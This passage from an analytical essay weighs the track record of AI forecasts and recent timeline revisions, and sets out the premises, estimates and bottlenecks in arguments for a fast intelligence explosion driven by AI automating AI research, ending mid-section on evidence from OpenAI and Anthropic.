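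Dreyfus could fairly answer that he had described the programs of 1965 and set no limit on later ones. Muehlhauser had expected to find Dreyfus's report unimpressive, but judged that its criticisms of 1960s AI methods were largely correct and mostly for the right reasons. However, Dreyfus often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something when he meant that a computer programmed with those methods could not. Taken literally, this was a much stronger claim than his arguments supported, and later machines showed it was false.

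Better evidence comes from forecasts with numbers attached. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to predict matters such as AI progress, climate technology and nuclear risk. Some were experts on these subjects. Others were *superforecasters*, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how probable each group had thought the AI results that actually occurred:

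| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Their score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Their score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Their score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

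Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The four results were not independent, since the same improvements in language models lay behind all of them. If they had been independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by a factor of about 65. If the Olympiad result had guaranteed the other three, the factor would be only 3.7 (8.6 divided by 2.3). The true factor is probably somewhere in between, which is still a good reason to trust the experts more on this subject.

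The superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts over all 38 questions with known answers. Both groups were too optimistic about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The superforecasters expected it to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Most individuals in both groups would have been at least as accurate if they had assumed that nothing would change or extended the current trend. People who did well on the short-term questions did not share a particular view about long-term dangers, so the tournament does not show whose opinion of an intelligence explosion to trust.

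The pattern continued after 2022. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups of forecasters, including himself, against 18 months of progress. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but AI reached 94 percent by September.

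AI researchers made the largest error. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes a survey in which the median forecast for when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, less than two years after the survey, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes, with a computer-checked proof. Todd had put the chance at 7 percent by the end of 2027.

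By Todd's count, the leaders of AI companies made the best forecasts. They were a little too optimistic, but someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. Over those 18 months, their inside knowledge seems to have mattered more than their bias. This counts against the common advice, which Karnofsky gave in *AI Timelines*, not to rely only on people who build AI to say when it will transform the world. He compared doing so to asking oil companies to forecast climate change. He was still right that building and forecasting are different skills.

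Recent errors have gone in both directions. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027, was too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75 percent. AI researchers in an older survey made both kinds of error. They expected AI to write simple sorting programs in 2026, but it did so in 2021, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. They also expected AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as anyone by about 2021, but neither had happened when the magazine checked.

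Forecasters were also mostly right about the wider economy. Todd notes that they expected AI to have little effect on total output or employment by now, and so far it has had little. But AI passed tests of mathematics and coding years earlier than they expected. Anyone who cites the recent record as evidence for an explosion has to explain why the tests are a better guide than the economy.

### Current forecasts

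The AI Futures Project, the group that published *AI 2027*, made one of the largest recent revisions. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, the most optimistic of them had given this only an even chance before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

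An outside estimate of how much AI is already speeding up AI research did the most to change the group's minds. Even in the fastest version of their own August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 percent chance. Nine days after the group's post, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts said superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

A broader panel of experts and superforecasters gave much later dates in April and May. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Under the panel's demanding definition, an AI system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. It must also outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90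 percent of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks. More than half of the panel must agree that such a system exists.

The 2027 and 2050 forecasts are for different milestones, so the 23 years between them don't measure how far apart the two groups are. An AI company could replace its researchers with AI while hospitals and law firms still need people for a tenth of their work. The panel's dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and both groups gave that a median probability of 80 percent. Of that 80 percent, the experts put a quarter before 2039 and half before 2050, which means roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050.

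Small changes in wording can move a forecast by decades. In 2023, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The respondents gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047. They gave the same chance that all occupations would be fully automated by 2116, although the two outcomes sound nearly the same.

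Some forecasts can still be compared, because one milestone can imply another. AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks would meet most of the panel's definition of AGI. Anyone who gives such AI at least a 35 percent chance before 2028 should give the panel's AGI a similar chance by 2039, unless they expect companies to keep it off the market or charge too much for it. The panel put that chance at about 20 percent, so the two groups disagree, though by less than their headline dates suggest.

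They also answered six months apart, and the panel may have changed its mind since. One of its short-term forecasts already looked too low before the survey closed. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80 percent success rate. On 8 May, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours.

### Whether repeated revision is a fault

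People who predict AGI are often accused of moving the date whenever AGI fails to arrive. I. J. Good moved his date from 1978 to 1994, while forecasters in 2026 have been moving theirs earlier. In either case, it can seem that they should have foreseen the next revision.

This rests on a sound principle. A forecaster who knows she will give a claim a 30 percent chance tomorrow should give it 30 percent today. But the principle only requires her expected changes to average out to zero. Suppose she gives AGI by 2035 a 20 percent chance and is waiting for the results of an important experiment. If it succeeds, which has a one in four chance, her estimate will rise to 50 percent. Otherwise it will fall to 10 percent. The average, weighted by probability, is still 20 percent, but she has a three in four chance of revising downwards. A good forecaster can therefore make a long run of small changes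 in one direction, with an occasional large one in the other.

The principle also applies to the probability of a fixed claim, not to a date. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 3.4 percent chance of arriving in any given year. She will always say that it is as likely as not to arrive within 20 years, so each year without AGI moves her date a year later, even though she has made no mistake. Her forecasts would fit the joke that AI has been 20 years away for the past sixty years. If she is right about the yearly chance, sixty years without AGI had a probability of one in eight, which is some evidence against her, but not strong evidence.

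Recent revisions have also gone in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) follows individual forecasters, so changes in who is answering cannot skew the trend. In 2023 and 2024 most of them moved their AGI dates earlier, and in 2025 most moved them later. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier again. The writer treats other people's revisions as a hint about where his own estimate will go, and so as a reason to revise it immediately. Someone who followed that rule at the end of 2024 would have moved their date earlier, which was the wrong direction for the following year.

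The AI Futures Project has some reason to suspect that it reacted too slowly this year, because it shortened its forecasts three times in a row. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts slightly, and the large revision followed in November. But three changes in a row would go the same way one time in four even if each was equally likely to go either way. The model's 4 percent probability for what happened within three months is more worrying. A model that far off may well be wrong in other ways, and the group says that it has not yet worked out why the model failed. It checked its new forecast against several simple extrapolations. Most of them point to dates between mid-2027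 and mid-2028, but they rely on much of the same recent data.

The agreement among forecasters in 2026 should also count for less than their number suggests, because they read the same reports and often read each other. If a dozen people all move their predicted dates after the same announcement, their changes amount to one piece of evidence, plus some reassurance that the announcement was not easy to dismiss.

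### How far to correct a forecast

A reader can allow for a poor record by giving a forecast less weight. Suppose her own estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion by 2030 is 10 percent, and a group she respects estimates 70 percent. If she weights the two estimates equally, she arrives at 40 percent. If the history of AI forecasting persuades her to give the group only a quarter of the total weight, she arrives at 25 percent. If she ignores the group, she stays at 10 percent.

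The size and direction of the correction should depend on the kind of forecast. For test scores over the next year or two, the record is recent and fairly large, and progress has mostly been faster than predicted, so it makes sense to expect results somewhat sooner than forecasters do. For AGI, the clearest failures are half a century old and predicted its arrival too early, and no forecast of its arrival has yet come true. That record mainly supports Armstrong and Sotala's advice to be less certain. Someone who is 80 percent sure that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2040 might widen her 80 percent range to between 2027 and 2060, giving more probability to both a very early and a very late arrival.

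A sceptic has to apply the same correction to herself, because a confident "no" is also a forecast. Suppose she puts the probability of an explosion by 2035 at 2 percent, but thinks there is a one in five chance that her judgement about AI is no better than that of the superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of Olympiad gold. If she thinks 20 percent would be a fairer estimate in that case, her overall figure should be 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20, or 5.6 percent. Her estimate almost triples when she allows for the unreliability of AI forecasts, which she might have cited as a reason to dismiss an explosion.

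## What a case for fast self-improvement must establish

A forecaster's record affects how far to trust her, but it does not explain why AI research should speed itself up. For that she needs an argument about the feedback loop itself, and a complete one has five premises:

1. AI can do the research that improves AI.
2. Better AI does this research better.
3. The gains outrun the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.
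4. No bottleneck stops the loop.
5. All of this continues for many rounds.

Good argued for the first two premises and assumed the rest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that his intelligence explosion may not follow even if AI can do all AI research, because ideas may get harder to find or the self-improvement loop may run short of something it needs. Some premises have much better support than others, so which side must give the next argument depends on the premise.

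### Whether AI can do the research, and do it better

AI already does part of the research at companies such as Anthropic, so the forecaster has met that much of her burden of proof for the first premise. A sceptic can answer that AI will stay bad at other parts of the research, such as judging which ideas are worth testing. But AI's share of the work has been growing, so the sceptic should say which parts and why.

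The forecaster also doesn't have to show that AI research will be fully automated. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as a large set of tasks, some of which always remain for humans. An explosion can still happen in this model if the human share shrinks fast enough.

Chalmers tried to supply the second premise with his *proportionality thesis*, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine can design a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows from 100 to 110, then to 121, and passes 1,000 after 25 rounds. As evidence, he argued that the abilities of Alan Turing and an average person differed by a relatively small amount, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

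Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained. By the same reasoning, a baby that grows about 25 centimetres in its first year would be ten metres tall at forty. Thorstad accepts that the thesis may have held at some point, but an explosion needs it to hold through a long series of improvements. He also says that Chalmers conflates intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, and it is doubtful that Turing's computer could design anything.

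In his 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers admitted that he had no knockdown argument. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had objected that a series of ever smaller gains reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that he had defined the series so that every gain is at least a certain size. That answers McDermott's logical objection, but whether gains of that size will continue still depends on the proportionality thesis. Chalmers thought his argument might depend largely on this thesis, and he was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries had focused on it.

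He also passed on a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. A "superteacher" who surpassed every existing teacher could train even better teachers, so there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10 percent better probably does not produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and the pupils' brains would eventually limit the gains. Anyone who forecasts fast AI self-improvement has to explain why designing AI is different from teaching.

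She can avoid much of this by claiming only that better software might let the same computers run more copies of an AI researcher, or run each copy faster. Chalmers imagined a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. It would be formidable even if it were no cleverer than they were. Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI, estimates in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the computers that train a leading system could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it.

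But having more researchers makes up for lower ability only up to a point. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. A forecaster who relies on copies of an AI still has to show that they are good enough for the hardest parts of the research.

### Whether the gains outrun the difficulty

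In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the third premise into a formula:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the amount of design effort, adjusted for quality. *Recalcitrance* is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. Suppose a machine with an intelligence of 100 is gaining 10 points a month, and the effort it can put into its own design grows in proportion to its intelligence. When it reaches 200, it puts in twice the effort. What happens next depends on recalcitrance:

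- If recalcitrance has stayed the same, the machine gains 20 points a month. That is still 10 percent, so growth is exponential.
- If recalcitrance has halved, it gains 40 points a month, or 20 percent, and growth is speeding up.
- If recalcitrance has quadrupled, it gains 5 points a month, or 2.5 percent, and growth is fading.

Bostrom's model with an infinity at 18 months assumes the halving. He gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. If the first human-level AI were a simulated human brain, engineers could probably simplify it and make it run faster. An AI could also read the entire Library of Congress, or run on more and better hardware. Thorstad finds all of this plausible but thinks Bostrom reads too much into it, because reasons to expect some quick gains are little evidence that gains will continue. Humanity already has the Library of Congress, and Bostrom concedes that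 improvements to simulated brains may soon yield less and less. Bostrom also suggested that one clever insight might produce superintelligence, but Thorstad thinks this only restates the hope without giving evidence for it.

Bostrom's historical evidence was Moore's law. He supposed that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold, so maintaining the same pace of doubling took 18 times as much research.

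This is Thorstad's main example of how good ideas generally get harder to find. After adjusting for inflation, drug companies got more than 40 approved drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, so even a better angler is left with the harder ones.

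The best reply is that progress can still speed up if ideas get harder to find slowly enough. Forethought illustrates this with a toy model in which an AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency. After two months, the same computers can run two researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the next two take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the three last 2 months, 1.5 months and just over one month, and if the pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last, because each doubling also doubles the number of researchers.

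By this test, the semiconductor figures give Thorstad little support. At one doubling every two years, there were about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014. An eighteen-fold rise in effort means that each doubling took only about 14 percent more effort than the one before. If the researchers had been programs, and their number had doubled with every doubling in chip performance, each doubling would have taken about 57 percent as long as the last. The real industry could not have done this, because it also needed new factories and twice as many researchers rarely produce twice as much. But an eighteen-fold fall in productivity is compatible with an explosion. It even fits Bostrom's claim about hardware fairly well, since the effort per transistor fell enormously while the effort per doubling rose.

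Thorstad's better objection to Bostrom's use of Moore's law is that more transistors do not bring proportionate gains in intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. If intelligence in general behaves like this, exponential growth in intelligence would require inputs that grow faster than exponentially.

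Ord replies that growth can look linear or exponential depending on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in rating but exponentially in odds, and it is unclear which scale is the natural one. Ord's reply weakens the evidence from chess and Go, but it does not provide the measure of intelligence Thorstad asks for, which must both grow exponentially and track the ability to design better machines.

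Forethought proposes to avoid the problem by measuring research itself. It defines the *returns to software research*, r, as the number of times AI software doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Software has doubled when the same computers can do twice as much useful AI work. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. The definition already allows for ideas getting harder to find and for large inputs yielding small gains, so anyone who could measure r could settle both objections.

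So far, estimates of r are close to 1. Forethought's main data come from image recognition, where the research group Epoch AI compared gains in efficiency with the number of researchers. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) starts from the same figure and adjusts it. Tadepalli splits r into two numbers that must both exceed 1, one for efficiency (how much research a computer produces on tasks AI can already do) and one for capability (the share of tasks AI can do at all).

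| Source | What r describes | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Image recognition, with growing computing power | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Forethought | AI software, with fixed computing power | – | 0.5–2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software, with fixed computing power | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Tadepalli | Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |

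Every range includes values on both sides of 1. The first three rows also start from the same image recognition data, so the estimates are less independent than they look. Davidson and Houlden raise the figure of 1.4 to about 4 because software gains also make models more capable. They then lower it to 1.2, mainly because computing power would no longer be growing and the easiest improvements would be gone. They say guesswork significantly influences their results. An explosion occurs in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. It occurs in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

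Cunningham and colleagues calculate the threshold differently. They find that a one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They estimate that the recent effect is about 9 percent and rising.

Someone who confidently expects an explosion has to explain why r is well above 1, and someone who confidently rules one out has to explain why it is well below. AI companies hold most of the data that could settle the question.

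### Bottlenecks

If a machine eliminates nine hours of a ten-hour job, the job still takes an hour, so speeding up nine tenths of a process makes the whole process at most ten times faster. Thorstad argues that a single step that is hard to speed up could limit the whole self-improvement process in this way. He points to mining, building factories and generating power, which are unlikely to become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

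A tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress into a year. If AI learns to do nine tenths of the remaining work, only a hundredth of the total stays slow, and the limit rises to a hundredfold. The tenfold limit also assumes that extra work on one task can never make up for too little work on another. Tadepalli assumes that it partly can. With nine tenths of the tasks automated and unlimited AI labour to do them, his formula gives a limit of about 370 times the original research output.

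Forethought avoids the problem of mines and factories by considering an explosion in software alone, on computers that already exist. But AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and a million of them sharing a fixed number of computers would wait a long time for their turn. Forethought replies that more efficient software lets each experiment use less computing power and that small experiments can stand in for large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

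The evidence is divided on whether research labour can substitute for computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 and gets opposite answers from two models. In the main model, labour is a good substitute, so many more AI researchers could keep progress going. In the other, which allows for the growing size of the most advanced experiments, labour hardly substitutes for computing power, and more researchers would achieve little without more computers.

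Nobody can prove that there are no bottlenecks, so it is fair to ask the sceptic to name one and say roughly how tight it is. Sceptics have done this for experiments. The forecaster should now provide some evidence that small experiments are a good enough guide to large ones, perhaps from a company that gives some teams much less computing power than others and compares what they discover.

### How long each round takes

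Time can also be a bottleneck. Leading systems take months to train, and a new system cannot help with research until its training is finished.

Suppose the first round of improvement takes 12 months and each later round takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. The rounds last 12 months, 8.4 months, 5.9 months and so on, so even an unlimited number of them would fit into 12 ÷ (1 − 0.7), or 40 months. The table shows what happens if the factor is different, or if no round can take less than three months. The last column assumes that every round doubles the AI's capability.

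| Length of each later round | Rounds completed in 40 months | Rounds completed in 10 years | Capability after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 times the last | Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| 0.7 times the last, but at least 3 months | 7 | 33 | About 8.6 billion times the original |
| Same as the last | 3 | 10 | 1,024 times |
| 1.2 times the last | 2 | 6 | 64 times |

The three-month minimum doesn't affect the first four rounds. Growth in those rounds is faster than exponential because each doubling takes less time than the last. After that, capability doubles every three months, which is very fast but only exponential, so it never becomes infinite.

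Ord proves in general that capability can become infinite at a finite date only if the rounds of improvement shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. If the nth round takes 12/n months, the rounds last 12, 6, 4 and 3 months and keep shrinking towards zero, but their total length still grows without limit. The gains must also add up without limit. The machine that gained 10 points, then 5, then 2.5 could go through infinitely many rounds in 40 months and never reach 120.

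If each round of self-improvement has a minimum length, capability cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large the gain per round. If each round takes at least three months, for example, there are at most 40 in ten years, and 40 finite gains make a finite total. The usual economic equations leave out this limit because they treat improvement as continuous, as though a system could benefit from each discovery the instant it was made. In the most common of these equations, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity by a finite date. When rounds take time, growth can stay faster than exponential for as long as the gains per round keep rising, but capability is still finite at every date. A system that improved by 10 percent in its first month, 20 percent in its second, 30 percent in its third and so on would be about 310 times better after a year.

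Ord thinks the loops through which AI could improve itself very likely have a minimum length. Some take decades, such as developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology. Developing better methods for the main stage of training takes months. Redesigning the software tools around a model might take seconds, but that changes only a small part of the system, so the gains would probably run out soon.

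Forethought answers that AI companies could use some of their gains to shorten training runs. If software became 30 times more efficient, a company could train a system three times faster and use the remaining tenfold gain to make it bigger. That could shorten development cycles considerably, but each further cut would use up gains that could have made the system better. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a related limit. He compares self-improvement to an epidemic, with a reproduction number that is above 1 when gains in research ability lead to still larger gains in the next cycle. If the number is 1.5, a small gain can grow by at most half in each cycle, however much money or computing power the company adds, so the company has to shorten the cycle to go faster.

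### How long the loop can continue

Even if the rounds stay short, the growth will eventually end. Thorstad's last objection is that physical limits will end it, as they are ending Moore's law. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if they draw too much power, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

These are mostly limits on hardware, and a software explosion might make large gains before it needed better chips. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software could still become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient after AI first automates AI research. Part of this estimate comes from comparing AI training with human learning. They assume that training the first such AI would take about 10²⁸ calculations, while a human brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ during a lifetime of learning, so matching the brain's efficiency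 would be a 10,000-fold gain. The rest depends on how much more efficiently than a brain a machine could learn, which they call a massive uncertainty. Chalmers argues more simply that it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to the highest possible intelligence.

Limits therefore do not rule out an explosion, but growth may not continue until it reaches them. In Davidson and Houlden's model, r falls steadily as software approaches its limit, so progress starts to slow long before it stops. On their central estimate, r starts at 1.2 and would drop below 1 after a sixth of the possible doublings.

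Present-day measurements cannot settle how long the loop would continue. Ord shows that whether growth heads towards infinity depends on the whole future course of the process, so no measurement over a limited period can confirm it or rule it out. An r of 1.5 in 2026 would be some evidence for an explosion, but Thorstad's complaint about Turing would apply to it too. Speed alone is even weaker evidence. Burtsev points out that a company can progress quickly just by spending more, while a loop that has just begun to reinforce itself may be too slow to notice.

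The forecaster must make the next argument about this premise, and the longer she says the loop will run, the stronger that argument needs to be. But a sceptic who says the loop will stop after two or three rounds also needs a reason for choosing that number.

### Which claims need the strongest proof

Ord's result helps clarify how much a forecaster has to prove. A forecaster who predicted literally infinite intelligence by some date would have to show that rounds of improvement can become arbitrarily short and that the gains never run out. Hardly anyone believes this, so refuting it would not refute most forecasts of fast self-improvement.

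The singularity hypothesis requires less, but still a lot. Ben Goertzel and Richard Loosemore set the minimum for an intelligence explosion at 100 to 1,000 times the human level. If each round doubles capability, a thousandfold gain takes ten rounds. That would take just over four years with the three-month minimum, ten years if every round took a year, and 26 years if each round took 1.2 times as long as the last. The forecaster can therefore accept a minimum length for rounds, but she has to show that ten doublings in a row are possible and that they amount to a thousandfold gain in intelligence rather than efficiency. Thorstad's objections are strongest here, because a small rise in difficulty matters more over ten rounds than over two and a bottleneck has more time to appear.

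An intelligence explosion that packs several years of progress into one requires much less. Davidson and Houlden expect software progress to become about eight times faster as soon as AI can replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 copies that each think 30 times as fast. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to growing computing power. Eight years of software progress in one year would therefore equal four years of overall AI progress, even if r were exactly 1 and progress accelerated no further. On their central estimates, each doubling of software at first takes only about 3 percent less time than the one before, so most of the speed comes from the initial jump.

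If r were 0.7, progress would slow down from the start, so there would be no intelligence explosion. But if the first doubling took a month, software would still improve about thirtyfold in under a year. A forecaster who predicts only such a burst does not need the third or fifth premise.

Davidson and Houlden put the chance of more than three years of AI progress in one year at about 60 percent, and the chance of more than ten at about 20 percent. Both figures assume that AI has fully automated AI research and that nobody pauses it for safety or legal reasons. A forecaster who defends the 60 percent figure mostly has to justify the size of the initial jump, which Davidson and Houlden estimate at between twofold and 32-fold, based partly on a survey of five researchers. Defending the 20 percent figure also requires showing that r stays high for many doublings and that software is far from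 its limits.

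## How evidence of AI speeding up AI research should move a forecaster

No company has fully automated AI research, but in 2026 several released evidence on how fast their research is going and how much AI contributes to it. A forecaster can weigh each piece of evidence by asking how probable it would be if an intelligence explosion were beginning somewhere in the industry, and how probable it would be if people with more computing power and better tools were making steady progress, with an occasional jump. Only the ratio of these two probabilities, the Bayes factor, should change her credence.

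The news that AI writes most of a company's code is weak evidence by this test. It might be 95 percent probable if an explosion is beginning and 80 percent probable if progress is steady, since companies would use good programming tools in either case. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.2, which would raise a credence of 10 percent to about 12 percent.

### OpenAI's falling loss

A more surprising piece of evidence concerns *pretraining*, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly the model predicts text. Raschka explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that token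 is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so it is 0.69 if the probability was 50 percent and 2.3 if it was 10 percent. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over all the tokens in a test set.

OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's loss figures in November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that AI developers should use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. At these losses, the typical probability a model gives the correct token is 37, 40 and 47 percent, respectively.

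OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line with one bend to these losses, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend, in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast.

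Part of that ratio comes from how slowly loss fell in the earlier years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from later stages of training. But loss had fallen by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out within about a year of each other. That is at least half the 2026 rate, at a time when AI did almost none of the research.

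In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't involve self-improvement. On this account, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and used computing power it already had for a few progressively larger training runs. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw doesn't claim certainty but calls this account the hypothesis to beat.

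The timing favours gw. A model released in February or March 2026 depended on research from 2025, when AI was contributing much less, so AI can hardly have caused the bend. It may have done more to keep loss falling later in 2026.

The bend could also be partly an artefact of measurement. Toby Ord has raised this worry, though Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that he is right. OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for the change, its chart may understate progress before 2026 and exaggerate the bend.

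Raschka would like to see the same chart with computing power on the horizontal axis. If the 2026 models had the losses that someone in 2023 would have predicted from their computing power, larger training runs would explain the acceleration. If their losses were lower, better methods must have helped, though the chart would not show whether people or AI had found them.

AI could plausibly find methods that make training more efficient. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public training data and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better designs made it only 3.7 times more efficient. They relay Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many improvements to data are the kind an automated researcher could find by trial and error. They also warn that data quality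 may matter less for large models.

Loss leaves out a large part of AI progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from *reinforcement learning*, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that capability improves about half as fast among downloadable models with the same loss as it does among the best downloadable models. A company's overall progress could therefore speed up without a bend in its loss trend, or not speed up despite one.

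### A doubling at Anthropic

METR has also tried to measure the speed-up directly. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) describes an 11-week investigation of Anthropic by a small METR team between August and October 2026. The team examined computing power, staffing, employee surveys, and test results for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration. If that means 80 percent of the additional pace, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times what it had been.

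The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the team includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

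The AI Futures Project based its sharp revision of 10 November mainly on METR's outside estimate, published five days earlier, of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Drawing on it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. That threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause of the speedup.

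The best rival explanation comes from nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024. It runs roughly as follows:

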